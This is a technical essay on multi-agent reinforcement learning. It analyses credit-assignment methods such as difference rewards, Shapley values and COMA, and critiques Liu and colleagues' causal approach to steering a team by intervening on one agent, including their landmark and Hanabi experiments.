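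With three lifters, the first to arrive adds nothing, the second adds 10 and the third adds nothing. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so each receives 10/3. With two lifters, each comes second half the time and receives 5. The shares always add up to what the whole group earns. In general, agent i's share is

Shᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where v(C) is what a group C can earn, |C| is the number of agents in it, and the sum runs over all groups that don't include i. The factorials give the probability that exactly the agents in C arrive before i.

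| | Team reward | Each lifter's difference reward | Each lifter's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents lift | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Three agents lift | 10 | 0 | 10/3 |

Wang and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Their Shapley Q-value replaces v(C) with the expected future return of group C, given the current state and the actions of its members. The agent's score is again the average of what it adds to each possible group. A team of 20 has 524,288 groups that leave out any particular agent, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as teams grow. They therefore use an approximation, and train a network to predict directly how much an agent adds to a group. In three simulated tasks (navigation, pursuit and traffic), their agents learned significantly faster than those trained with the alternatives, including COMA.

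But a fair division of the reward can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose each lifter also reduces the team reward by 1. The reward is then 7 with three lifters and 8 with two, so one of the three should stop. The difference reward for lifting is 7 − 8 = −1, which correctly favours stopping for any one of them, though if all three stop at once, the box stays on the floor. The Shapley value of lifting is 10/3 − 1 = 7/3, while an agent that doesn't lift gets 0. An agent that maximised its Shapley value would therefore keep lifting, even though the team reward would be higher if it alone stopped.

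Wang and colleagues argue that Shapley values guarantee the highest team return, but their argument relies on the game being convex, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group within it. The box game isn't convex even when lifting is free, because the second lifter adds 10 and the third adds nothing. Any two agents could earn 10 without the third, so giving every pair at least 10 would require the three shares to total at least 15, but the team earns only 10. The guarantee doesn't cover teams with spare members, which are common.

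### Difference rewards over a long task

The difference reward's own guarantee also weakens when a task has many steps. If agent i receives Dᵢ at every step, its return is

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₜ R(sₜ, a₋ᵢ,ₜ, cᵢ).

At any one step, the agent can't change the subtracted term. But the later states in that second sum depend partly on its earlier actions, so it can raise its own return by leading the team into states where the default action would do badly.

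A two-step game shows how this can go wrong. At the first step, robot A leaves a gate open or shuts it, and the team earns nothing. At the second step, robot B must bring in a load. If the gate is open, B can do this alone, and the team earns 10 whatever A does. If the gate is shut, the team earns 8 if A helps lift the load over it and 0 if A waits. A's default action is to wait.

| A's first action | Team's return if A then helps | Sum of A's difference rewards |
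|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gate open | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Shuts the gate | 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

A earns more by shutting the gate, because that makes its help necessary. The team loses 2.

Published papers disagree on whether difference rewards bias learning. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, add up difference rewards over a whole run and give a proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, say that difference rewards can severely bias agents away from the team's objective. The gate game supports Li and colleagues. Castellini and colleagues' proof assumes that the whole subtracted sum doesn't depend on the agent's current action, which is true for the current step but not for later ones.

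Castellini and colleagues subtract the reward averaged over the agent's current policy, rather than the reward for a default action, so their method has a different form of the bias. In any state, the agent's expected reward under that policy equals the amount subtracted, whatever its teammates do. Its later difference rewards therefore average zero, and on average its update reflects only the immediate reward. In the gate game, A would get no guidance on whether to leave the gate open.

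The agents still did well in two grid-world tasks. In one, the team had to spread out over a set of landmarks, and in the other it had to keep a randomly moving prey in view. Both tasks reward the team at every step for being in the right place, so a short-sighted update may have been enough.

Li and colleagues propose a repair that still subtracts the agent's average reward at each step, but also adds back the corresponding term for the next step, with the usual discount. Over a run, each later subtraction cancels against the addition made one step earlier. Only the subtraction for the current step remains, so the expected gradient is the same as with the team reward. The designer can also mix the plain team return with the full sum of difference rewards. The full sum worked best in a simple game where no action changed the later payoffs, but they found that giving it too much weight could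 significantly hurt performance in other tasks.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA avoids the problem by using the comparison as a baseline, a number that a policy gradient method subtracts from an agent's return to reduce noise. Freed and colleagues note that an agent's baseline may depend on the state and on its teammates' actions, but not on the agent's own action. MAPPO's estimate of the team's future return depends on the state but not on teammates' current actions. In the game where each agent adds +1 or −1, such an estimate would leave all the noise from teammates in place, while a baseline that includes their actions could remove it.

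Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced the method. During training, a central network called a critic learns Q(s, a), the expected future return after joint action a in state s. For each agent, COMA takes the value of the joint action that the team chose and then asks the critic what the value would have been for each of the agent's other actions, with the teammates' actions unchanged. It averages these values according to the agent's current policy and subtracts the result:

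Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σᵦ πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b),

where b runs over all the agent's possible actions and hᵢ is what the agent has observed. If the difference, known as the advantage, is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its action.

In the two-door game, suppose A chooses each door half the time and B has gone right. The value is 10 if A also goes right and 0 if A goes left, so the baseline is 5. A's advantage is +5 for going right and −5 for going left.

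Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Once the state and the teammates' actions are fixed, the baseline is a constant. Its average effect on agent i's gradient is that constant multiplied by

Σₓ πᵢ(x) ∇ log πᵢ(x) = Σₓ ∇πᵢ(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of the agent's actions always add up to 1. The proof works for long tasks too, because COMA subtracts one baseline from the value of everything that follows an action. It doesn't subtract something from each later reward. (Li and colleagues remark that the full sum of difference rewards corresponds to COMA's advantage, but the two differ in exactly this way.) In the gate game, suppose A picks its first action by tossing a coin and always helps if the gate is shut. The values are 10 for open and 8 for shut, the baseline is 9, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A learns to leave the gate open.

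COMA needs neither a simulator that can return to an earlier state nor a default action. Its critic also keeps the calculation manageable by taking the teammates' actions as input and producing one value for each of the agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs per agent instead of one for each of the 100,000 joint actions.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. All agents received the same reward, based on damage done and taken, with extra points for kills and victories. The table shows the average percentage of battles won at the end of training, over 35 trials of each method. The column for independent learning shows the better of two versions. The next column is for a central critic like COMA's but with an ordinary baseline, the average value of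 the state.

| Battle | Independent learning | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

Moving from independent learning to a central critic added between 8 and 27 percentage points. The counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10 points in all four battles, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in three of them.

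### When the estimates of credit are poor

The proof that COMA's baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient doesn't cover how well the critic learns. To compute the baseline, the critic must estimate the values of actions that the agent rarely takes, using few examples. Its training targets also keep changing, because an action's value depends on policies that are still changing.

Castellini and colleagues found that these problems grew with team size. COMA easily learned good policies for three agents in the landmark task, but it struggled with larger teams. In the pursuit task with five or eight agents, it did worse than independent learners that used only the team reward. The researchers also compared the critic's predictions with values estimated from repeated simulations, and found large errors in the landmark task. In the pursuit task, the critic seemed to have converged early to the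 values of a poor policy.

Their alternative was to learn the reward function instead of the long-term value. This is easier because the reward for a given state and joint action doesn't change during training. Agents that used the learned reward function did better than COMA in every test, though they too fell short of the best results in the landmark task with larger teams. Agents given the exact reward function did well at every team size, which suggests that errors in the learned function held the others back.

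More recent work points to another weakness of COMA. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, trained three agents in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, with a 5% chance that one agent would stop instead of acting as it had chosen. They then checked how much lower each method rated the agent that had stopped than its teammates. They used the same PPO-style training throughout and changed only the way of calculating the advantage. (PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, limits how far each update can move a policy.)

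The standard calculation in MAPPO gives every agent the same advantage, so it couldn't single out the agent that had stopped. COMA could, but its agents won clearly fewer battles. Kim and colleagues attribute COMA's lower win rate to its one-step estimates, which are prone to large errors. The other methods combine the rewards received over several steps. Kim and colleagues' own method, which applies a baseline like COMA's to multi-step estimates, most clearly distinguished the agent that had stopped. Among the multi-step methods, those with better credit assignment also had more wins, although the gains eventually levelled off.

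### Learning from the team reward alone

Agents can also do well without separate estimates of their contributions. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO agents, trained on the team reward, matched or beat leading methods on the StarCraft benchmark, including methods designed to assign credit. Yu and colleagues reported similarly strong results for MAPPO in 2022. Li and colleagues, who proposed their own credit assignment method, acknowledged MAPPO's strong results and noted that COMA lagged far behind the leading methods on the same benchmark.

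These results are compatible with the noise calculation, because noise from teammates averages out with enough data. StarCraft teams are also fairly small, and a simulator can supply millions of steps. In the game where each agent adds +1 or −1, a team of three needs only four trials of each action. An inaccurate estimate of credit can easily harm learning more than that amount of noise.

Newer comparisons still favour assigning credit to individual agents when the method does it accurately. Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both report better results with individual credit than with MAPPO's shared advantage. But Kim and colleagues' test with the stopping agent favours methods that can single out one agent, and it used a team of only three. If noise from teammates is the main obstacle, individual credit should help more in teams of 50 or 100, but a critic that takes every agent's actions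 into account is also harder to train at that size.

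## Why would maximising the team reward maximise the causal effect of steering one agent?

Researchers who work on credit assignment take the shared reward as given and look for better ways to learn from it. Liu and colleagues start from a designer who may want to change how a whole team behaves by steering one of its members, and argue that this aim gives a reason to use the shared reward. In one of their examples, a group of self-driving cars is merging onto a motorway. Instructing every car at once is impractical, partly because the cars have no common communication protocol, but a designer might be able to tell one car to slow down or give way at a critical moment. The surrounding cars could then coordinate around what it does.

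### Decisions that depend on other decisions

Liu and colleagues describe a team with a multi-agent influence diagram. Koller and Milch (2003) proposed this kind of graph in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* because the usual ways of writing down a game hide much of its structure. The graph has chance variables, which nature sets; decision variables, which the agents set; and utility variables, which record what each agent gains. When making a decision, an agent knows only the variables with arrows into that decision.

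For example, Alice wants to build a patio. It would be worth more to her if her neighbour Bob's tree didn't block the view of the ocean. She can secretly poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree looks sick, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor has come but not how healthy the tree is. The diagram has an arrow to Bob's decision from the tree's condition, but not from the poisoning, because he doesn't know about it.

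Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if an agent needs to know the policy for the first to find the best policy for the second. Both the poisoning and Bob's choice about the doctor are relevant to Alice's decision whether to build. A relevance graph shows these links as arrows between decisions. If the arrows form no loop, one can solve the game decision by decision, starting with one that doesn't depend on any other. In the two-door game the arrows form a loop, because A's best door depends on B's policy and B's best door depends on A's.

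Liu and colleagues use these loops to explain why independent learners may fail to reach an equilibrium. One remedy is centralised training, which corresponds to solving all the decisions in a loop together. A designer could also break the loop from outside by guiding every agent, but Liu and colleagues propose guiding only one. They acknowledge that the designer must know the diagram's structure in advance, which may be hard in a realistic setting.

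### Changing one policy before the others reply

The intervention comes from Hammond and colleagues, who extend the diagram with an extra variable for each agent's policy. Arrows link these variables wherever one agent's choice of policy depends on another's. A post-policy intervention overrides an action without changing these variables. A pre-policy intervention changes one of them, and the change spreads along the arrows as the other agents choose their policies in response. The two interventions differ in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in who moves first in the game.

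A job market example shows how much this can matter. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In the equilibria of this game, the worker's average payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5.

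Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university while the firm keeps its old hiring policy. The worker's average payoff then lies between −1.5, if the firm rejects graduates, and 3.5. Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this when it chooses its policy. A degree no longer carries information about the worker. The firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so it offers everyone a job. The worker's average payoff is 5 minus an average university cost of 0.75, or 4.25.

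The lottery isn't part of any equilibrium of the original game, so a pre-policy intervention can produce behaviour the agents would never have settled on without it.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* treats commitment as an intervention of the same kind. In one example, a leader has an action that is better for it whatever the follower does, and it gets a payoff of 2 by taking that action. If the leader commits to the other action before the game begins, the follower changes its reply and the leader gets 3. A designer who steers one agent before its teammates have settled on how to act makes such a commitment on the agent's behalf.

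Liu and colleagues leave the targeted agent more freedom than this. They add a "pre-decision", which is an extra input to the agent's own decision. A rule called the pre-policy computes it from what the agent knows and a signal that represents the extra outcome the designer wants. The agent still chooses its own action, and its teammates learn to respond.

### From the causal effect to the team reward

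Let u* be the total utility the designer wants the team to reach. Liu and colleagues define the causal effect of an intervention as the difference between two probabilities of reaching it. With sums in place of their integrals, the definition is

effect = Σ_{σ in E′} P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ) − Σ_{σ in E} P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ).

Here σ is an equilibrium, P(σ) is the probability that the agents reach it, and U_tot is the total utility. E is the set of equilibria of the game without steering, and E′ is the reduced set that the intervention produces.

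The sum over E is the same whichever intervention the designer picks, so it can be ignored when comparing interventions. That leaves the probability of success under steering, which they rewrite as

P(U_tot = u* | do(I)) = Σ_σ P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ | do(I)),

where I is the intervention and σ now ranges over all joint policies.

To turn this into something agents can learn, they apply Bayes' rule:

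P(σ | U_tot = u*, do(I)) ∝ P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ | do(I)).

The left-hand side is the probability that the agents are following σ, given that the designer has steered one of them and the team has reached the target. This probability depends on the total utility, U_tot, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner needs to observe U_tot to find the best joint policy. They add in an appendix that this requirement "directly aligns with the use of a shared team reward" in much earlier work. Their own method trains on the sum of the task reward and the secondary reward.

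### The effect in the two-door game

In the two-door game, let the secondary utility be 1 whenever A goes right. The total is then 11 if both robots go right, 10 if both go left, 1 if only A goes right and 0 if only B does. The designer wants the total to be 11. As before, without steering, both robots go right in half of all runs and both go left in the other half.

| | Probability of reaching 11 | Average task utility | Average total utility |
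|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| A forced right, B adapts | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| A forced right, B's policy fixed | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

If B adapts to A, the causal effect is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If B keeps the policy it had learned, it still goes left in half of the runs, and the effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The task reward falls in this second case, because the runs that used to earn 10 by going left now earn no task reward. The probability of reaching the target doesn't reflect this loss, since those runs weren't reaching 11 before either.

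The gain of 0.5 therefore comes entirely from B's response. Liu and colleagues' definition fits well when teammates can adapt. The two-door game is simple enough that we can check each remaining step of their argument by hand.

### Where the equilibrium probabilities come from

Taken literally, the definition of the effect can't give +0.5. The sum over E′ includes only some of the equilibria in the sum over E. If P(σ) has the same value in both sums, going from E to E′ can only remove terms, none of which is negative, so the effect can never be above zero. When E′ contains only the both-right equilibrium, each sum is 1 × 0.5 and the effect is 0, even though the steering works every time.

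The definition gives the right answer only if P(σ) in the sum over E′ is the probability of σ after steering, which is 1 for both-right. The version with do(I) makes this explicit, and Liu and colleagues maximise that version, so the problem is mostly notational. Because that version covers all joint policies, it can also handle cases like the university lottery, where the intervention leads to behaviour outside the original set of equilibria.

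The rules of a game determine which equilibria exist, but how often learning agents reach each one also depends on the learning algorithm and its starting point. The causal effect of steering one agent therefore depends on all three. For example, forcing A right would have an effect of only 0.1 if 90% of unsteered runs already ended with both robots going right, but an effect of 0.9 if 10% did.

Hammond and colleagues don't need these probabilities, because they answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, and treat a probability distribution over policies as optional. In the two-door game, their answer would be that the probability of reaching 11 is either 0 or 1 without steering, and 1 if A is forced right and B adapts. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* includes a strict test of this kind, which requires the desired outcome to be at least as likely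 in the worst equilibrium after the intervention as in the best one before it. Forcing A right passes because both probabilities are 1, while leaving A alone fails because the probability is 0 in the worst equilibrium and 1 in the best.

However, this test would reject an intervention that works in 95% of runs, which a designer might be happy with. When the agents are computer programs, a designer can also measure the probabilities by training the team many times with steering and many times without, then counting how many runs reach the target. This makes Liu and colleagues' definition usable in practice, although a result for one algorithm may not hold for another.

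### What the existence proof guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that at least one intervention doesn't lower the probability of the target, and that at least one achieves the largest possible causal effect. The first result follows immediately because the designer can always choose to do nothing.

The proof that a best intervention exists uses the extreme value theorem. By this theorem, the probability of reaching the target, as a function of the intervention, has a maximum if two conditions hold. The set of possible interventions must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its edges. The function must also be upper semicontinuous, which allows it to jump as long as its value at the jump is no lower than the values it approaches from either side.

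The proof has to allow for jumps because an agent's best reply can change abruptly. Suppose the designer can make A go right with any probability p. B's best reply is left when p is below 0.5 and right when p is above 0.5. The probability of reaching 11 is therefore 0 when p is below 0.5 and equal to p when p is above 0.5, with a jump at p = 0.5. Its maximum is 1, at p = 1.

Liu and colleagues assume upper semicontinuity, which can fail. Suppose the designer instead wanted A to go left and B to go right, and B goes left whenever it is indifferent. The probability of this outcome is 1 − p when p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The designer can get as close to a probability of 0.5 as they like by choosing p just above 0.5, but can never reach it, so there is no best intervention. This hardly matters in practice, because an intervention that achieves 0.499 is almost as good as one that achieves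 0.5.

More seriously, the largest possible effect may be zero. If every unsteered run already ended with both robots going right, no intervention could improve on that. The same is true if the extra outcome depends on something the targeted agent can't affect. The proof also doesn't show which agent to steer, which Liu and colleagues chose by hand, or that a learning algorithm will find the best intervention. It therefore doesn't establish their stronger claim that steering can provably achieve both the task and the designer's extra outcome.

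Proving that a maximum exists is a reasonable first step, because it makes little sense to maximise a quantity that has none. For a two-agent team, it is also easy to prove a stronger result. If the designer fixes A's policy at its part in the preferred equilibrium, and B has only one best reply, the pair reaches that equilibrium whenever B learns that reply. The two-door game meets this condition.

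The argument doesn't extend to larger teams without further assumptions, because after one robot's choice is fixed, the others still have to coordinate with each other. Suppose a third robot, C, joins the game. The team earns 10 if all three robots choose the same door, 6 if B and C choose the same door but A doesn't, and 0 if B and C choose different doors. Even with A fixed on the right, B and C can settle on the left, because either of them would lower the reward from 6 to 0 by switching alone.

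### Average utility and the chance of reaching a target

The causal effect depends on the probability of one particular total, u*, whereas reinforcement learning algorithms usually maximise the average return. The policy that makes u* most likely can differ from the one with the highest average return. Suppose one joint policy gives a total of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 8. If u* is 10, the first policy is better, because it reaches u* with probability 0.5 and the second never does. But the first policy's average is 5, so an algorithm that maximises the average return would choose the second.

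The conflict disappears if total utility can take only two values, u* and some lower value v. The average is then

v + (u* − v) × P(U_tot = u*),

which rises whenever the probability does. This is the case in the two-door game as long as the robots always end up at one of the two equilibria without randomising, since the total is then either 10 or 11. It stops being true once they can also fail to match. Forcing A right while B's policy stays fixed leaves the probability of 11 unchanged, but lowers the average total from 10.5 to 6.

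Secondary rewards are often graded, too. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the targeted agent's extra reward at each step depends on its distance from a chosen landmark. The episode total can take so many values that almost any policy has a negligible chance of producing any particular one, so a designer would need to replace the single value u* with a range or a minimum.

The best reply to this objection is that the two aims agree at the top of the scale. Suppose u* is the highest total possible and some joint policy reaches it every time. A policy can then have an average of u* only if it never misses, so maximising the average also maximises the probability. The two stay close for policies that are nearly optimal. If the next-highest total is d below u*, every miss costs at least d, and therefore

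P(U_tot ≠ u*) ≤ (u* − average total)/d.

In the two-door game, d is 1, so a pair with an average total of 10.9 misses the target in at most 10% of runs.

This reply is weaker when even the best policy can't reach the maximum every time because of luck, as in a card game with a shuffled deck. The designer could then give a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, because the average of that reward is the probability of success. But the agents would get no feedback until they first reached the target by chance.

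### Who observes total utility, and who receives it

Liu and colleagues' use of Bayes' rule doesn't quite support their conclusion. In the two-door game, only the both-right policy gives a total of 11. Given that a run reached 11, the probability that the robots were following that policy is 1, with or without steering. This probability therefore identifies the joint policy to aim for, but doesn't show whether an intervention makes the robots more likely to adopt it. P(U_tot = u* | do(I)) does show this, but it is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and writing the rule with a proportionality sign omits it.

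Their conclusion about observing total utility still holds, for a simpler reason. Somebody has to know how often each intervention leads to u* to compare them, but that could be the designer. Suppose the designer trains the pair with A forced left, with A free and with A forced right, and records average totals of 10, 10.5 and 11. The designer can then choose to force A right. Throughout, B receives only the 10 or 0 for the task and never learns that a secondary utility exists.

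Liu and colleagues' formal model doesn't give total utility to every agent either, since only the targeted agent receives the secondary part. Giving both parts to every agent would be what they call global intervention, the approach they want to improve on. Yet in describing their implementation, they write that the combined reward guides "the learning of the entire system". Other passages support the narrower reading, that only the targeted agent learns from the combined reward. For example, they keep the targeted agent's network separate from its teammates' networks, and they contrast their approach with methods that give every agent an extra reward.

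The difference is hard to determine for some of the algorithms that Liu and colleagues use. Their published code includes versions of their method for VDN and QMIX, which learn from a single team reward. If that reward contains the secondary utility, every agent's score is trained on it. The instructions for running the code don't specify how the secondary reward is divided.

In the two-door game, giving B the secondary utility as well would not change the equilibria. B can't change A's door, so the extra 1 adds the same amount to B's reward whether B goes left or right. It would only make B's reward noisier while A is still exploring. But in a longer task, B's actions could affect whether A achieves the extra outcome. If B received the secondary utility, it would have a reason to help A achieve that outcome, and might do so even when this made the team do worse at the task.

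The shared reward's important causal role comes from the task utility. B follows A to the right because B also receives 10 for a match. If B were rewarded only for going left, forcing A right would never lead to both going right, however long B trained. Liu and colleagues consider preferred equilibria that are among the best for the task, so a shared task reward ensures that no teammate loses by playing its part. This is a good argument for sharing the task utility with the whole team, but not for sharing the total.

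### When a small bonus leaves both equilibria in place

So far, the designer has forced A to go right. Liu and colleagues instead influence the targeted agent partly through its reward. The two-door game is a counterexample to their claim that the team will reach the preferred equilibrium if each agent maximises its own utility.

Suppose A receives a bonus w for going right. If both robots go left, A earns 10, and switching alone would earn it only w. As long as w is below 10, A has no reason to switch. Neither does B, so both going left is still an equilibrium, in which each robot maximises its own utility given what the other does. If w is above 10, A prefers the right door whatever B does, and B follows, so both going right is the only equilibrium.

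The loop in the relevance graph can remain after the bonus is added. If A receives the task utility as well as a bonus below 10, its best door still depends on B's policy, and B's best door still depends on A's. Liu and colleagues' graphs for steering a single agent contain no loop, which would be correct if the designer fixed A's policy, because A would have nothing to decide.

The bonus must exceed what the agent would lose by switching alone. In the warehouse example, a company that switches alone from speed to space gets 3 instead of 5, so a bonus of slightly more than 2 will make it switch. The other company then does best to follow, and both end up with a task payoff of 9.

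A smaller bonus can still help by making the preferred equilibrium easier to reach. Let A start by going right with probability p and B with probability q, and let both follow their own gradients at the same speed. A's slope is again 20q − 10 + w, and B's is 20p − 10. For a bonus below 10, the pair ends up going right if

p + q > 1 − w/20,

and going left if p + q is below that value. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, the share of runs that end with both going right is 1 − ½(1 − w/20)².

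| Bonus w | Runs that end with both going right | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | +0.05 |
| 5 | 72% | +0.22 |
| 9 | 85% | +0.35 |
| Above 10 | 100% | +0.50 |

A bonus can thus have a positive causal effect without removing the unwanted equilibrium. Its effect may be larger than the table suggests, because agents often begin training with roughly equal probabilities for all their actions. If p and q both start at exactly 0.5, any positive bonus sends the pair right, at least when there is no noise in the gradients. But if the designer introduces the bonus after the robots have settled on the left, any amount below 10 leaves them there.

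## What happened when only one agent was steered?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on two tasks in which a team can succeed in several ways. An earlier paper, *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024), proposed pre-policy interventions to steer AI agents towards the equilibrium a human wants. The newer experiments apply this idea to agents that learn as a team.

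### The tasks and the secondary outcomes

In the landmark task, three agents move around a flat space and have to cover three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to match agents to landmarks, and all three agents move at once, so they can easily head for the same landmark.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. The players build five piles, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and they score a point for each card they place. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. A hint uses one of the team's tokens, and a discard recovers one. The team loses a life when a player plays a wrong card, and it scores 0 if it loses all its lives. Good teams rely on conventions, shared habits that let teammates read more into a hint or a discard than its literal meaning. Most of the experiments used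 the two-player game.

In each task, Liu and colleagues picked one agent by hand and tried two secondary outcomes.

| Task | Secondary outcome | What the targeted agent receives at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Go to a fixed landmark | Minus its distance from that landmark | 0.6 (0.2 with QMIX) |
| Landmarks | Go to the landmark farthest from both teammates | Minus its distance from that landmark | 0.2 |
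| Hanabi | "5 Save": warn teammates about their 5s | −1 for giving some other hint while a teammate holds a 5 without a hint | 0.02 or 0.035 |
| Hanabi | "The Chop": discard predictably | −2 for discarding the wrong card, −1 for discarding when every card has a hint | 0.02 or 0.035 |

The bonus is zero or negative in all four cases, so it works as a penalty for departing from what the designer wants. The weight multiplies this penalty before it is added to the task reward. In Hanabi, with a weight of 0.02, breaking the 5 Save rule 30 times subtracts only 0.6 points, less than one successfully played card earns. If a team had already settled on another convention and would lose a whole point by leaving it, a penalty that small couldn't make the team switch. The bonus more likely works as the small bonuses did in the two-door game, by tipping the agents towards one equilibrium while they are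 still learning.

The fixed landmark is the closest to an arbitrary preference in these experiments. It is the first landmark in the agent's list, wherever that landmark is. By symmetry, the matching with the shortest total journey sends the targeted agent there in only a third of episodes, so the preference often makes the team travel farther. But it also makes the agent predictable. Once its teammates learn where it always goes, they have only two ways to divide the other two landmarks, instead of the six ways all three agents could divide all three.

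The other outcomes have more obvious value for the task. Each colour in Hanabi has only one 5, and a team that discards it can no longer complete that pile. Going to the landmark farthest from teammates is a sensible way to spread out, and unsteered agents did so more often as they trained. Their visits to the fixed landmark showed no such increase.

### Task performance rose as well

The targeted agent has an extra neural network, the pre-policy module. At each step, the module takes in the agent's observation and its previous secondary reward, and outputs numbers that feed into the agent's estimate of its actions' values. For algorithms such as MAPPO, the numbers go to the critic. The agent's whole network trains on the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus.

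Liu and colleagues added this to several standard algorithms and compared each steered team with an unsteered one. They trained with five random seeds and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. In the main results, which are for the fixed landmark and 5 Save, steered teams achieved the secondary outcome and also did better at the task. In four-player Hanabi, where coordination is harder, steering one agent again gave significantly higher scores than steering none.

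Steering one agent improved independent learning enough to match centralised training. In the landmark task, independent Q-learners with one steered agent did about as well as VDN. In Hanabi, steered independent learners matched or beat methods with centralised training. Independent learners also provide the clearest tests of steering one agent, because with VDN and QMIX the bonus may be part of a reward that every agent learns from.

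The advantage of steering depends partly on whether the unsteered agents used for comparison share a network. Liu and colleagues gave steered agents separate networks so that the bonus would change only the targeted agent's policy. They ran unsteered teams with both separate and shared networks. For the farthest landmark, steering generally beat unsteered agents with separate networks by a wide margin, but only matched those that shared one. The Chop results were similar, except that with IPPO the lead over separate networks was smaller too. A designer who can let all the agents share a network may therefore get much of the same improvement in the task without steering any of them. Sharing isn't always possible, for instance when different companies build the agents.

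Liu and colleagues take the success of independent learners as confirmation of their relevance graphs, which contain no loop when a designer steers one agent. The result fits that prediction, but ordinary reward shaping could also explain it. The bonus gives the targeted agent frequent feedback, and a more predictable agent is easier for its teammates to learn alongside. The graphs also contain no loop when the designer guides every agent, or when the targeted agent gets the bonus without the module. Both of these variants did worse at the task than the full method, so something other than the absence of a loop must explain the differences among the three.

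### Paying the bonus without the module

The most informative comparison removes the pre-policy module and keeps the bonus. One agent still receives the same extra reward for the same behaviour, but learns from it using its ordinary network.

| | Bonus | Module | Secondary outcome | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered team | No | No | Low | Lowest |
| Bonus only | Yes | No | High | Higher |
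| Full method | Yes | Yes | High | Highest |

The bonus alone was enough to produce the behaviour the designer wanted, so in these tasks a designer who cared only about the secondary outcome could have left out the module. This matters for the causal argument because the module is the part of the implementation that corresponds to the "pre-decision" in Liu and colleagues' theory.

The module's benefit was in the task score. Liu and colleagues conclude that it helps the targeted agent pursue the secondary outcome while still performing the task. This is plausible, because an agent that has information about how well it is achieving the secondary outcome may balance the two more easily.

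However, the module also makes the agent's network bigger. In the landmark task, the module's hidden layer had 64 units, as many as the main network's, and extra capacity can improve performance whatever its purpose. The module's input might also help. In Hanabi, the previous secondary reward indicates whether the agent's last move broke the convention, which could be useful information about the game's state.

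Testing an agent with the module and its usual inputs but no bonus would help to separate these explanations. If that agent also beat the unsteered team by a similar amount, the module would be a general improvement to the network and not specifically a way to reconcile two goals. Varying the bonus's weight would also be useful. If the bonus-only agent did worse at the task because the bonus distracted it, a smaller bonus might recover the lost performance without any module.

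### Steering one agent or all of them

Liu and colleagues also report that steering one agent gave consistently better task performance than guiding all of them. To guide all the agents, they used two existing methods that give every agent an additional reward: LIIR, which learns that reward, and LAIES, which was designed to combat lazy agents. They suggest that guiding everyone works less well in practice because it is hard to find helpful, non-conflicting goals for several agents.

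The comparison changes two things at once. The targeted agent received a bonus for a specific behaviour the designer chose, such as a convention that human players use. The agents trained with LIIR or LAIES received a different kind of reward, which was not based on that behaviour.

A fairer test would give the same convention bonus first to one Hanabi player and then to both. Liu and colleagues' published code has a setting for steering two agents, so this is easy to try. Until someone reports that comparison, the evidence favours a well-chosen bonus for one agent over two particular general-purpose methods, but it doesn't show that the second player would be better off without the bonus.

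### Which agent, and how much noise

The choice of which agent to steer made some difference. In a version of the landmark task with independent Q-learners, one agent was five times as fast as the other two. Steering a normal-speed agent led to modestly better team performance than steering the fast one, even though the fast agent could reach any landmark first. Liu and colleagues think the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents, which steering the fast one did little to ease. They leave how to choose an agent to future work.

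The researchers also tested whether steering still works with imperfect information by adding random noise to the agents' beliefs about the cards in Hanabi. The secondary outcome was The Chop, and the underlying algorithm was a version of value decomposition networks (VDN).

| When the noise was present | Noise level | Task performance of steered team | Following the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
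| Training and testing | 0.2 | Generally better than unsteered teams | Still effective |
| Training only | 0.05 | Better than unsteered teams | About the same as unsteered agents with separate networks |
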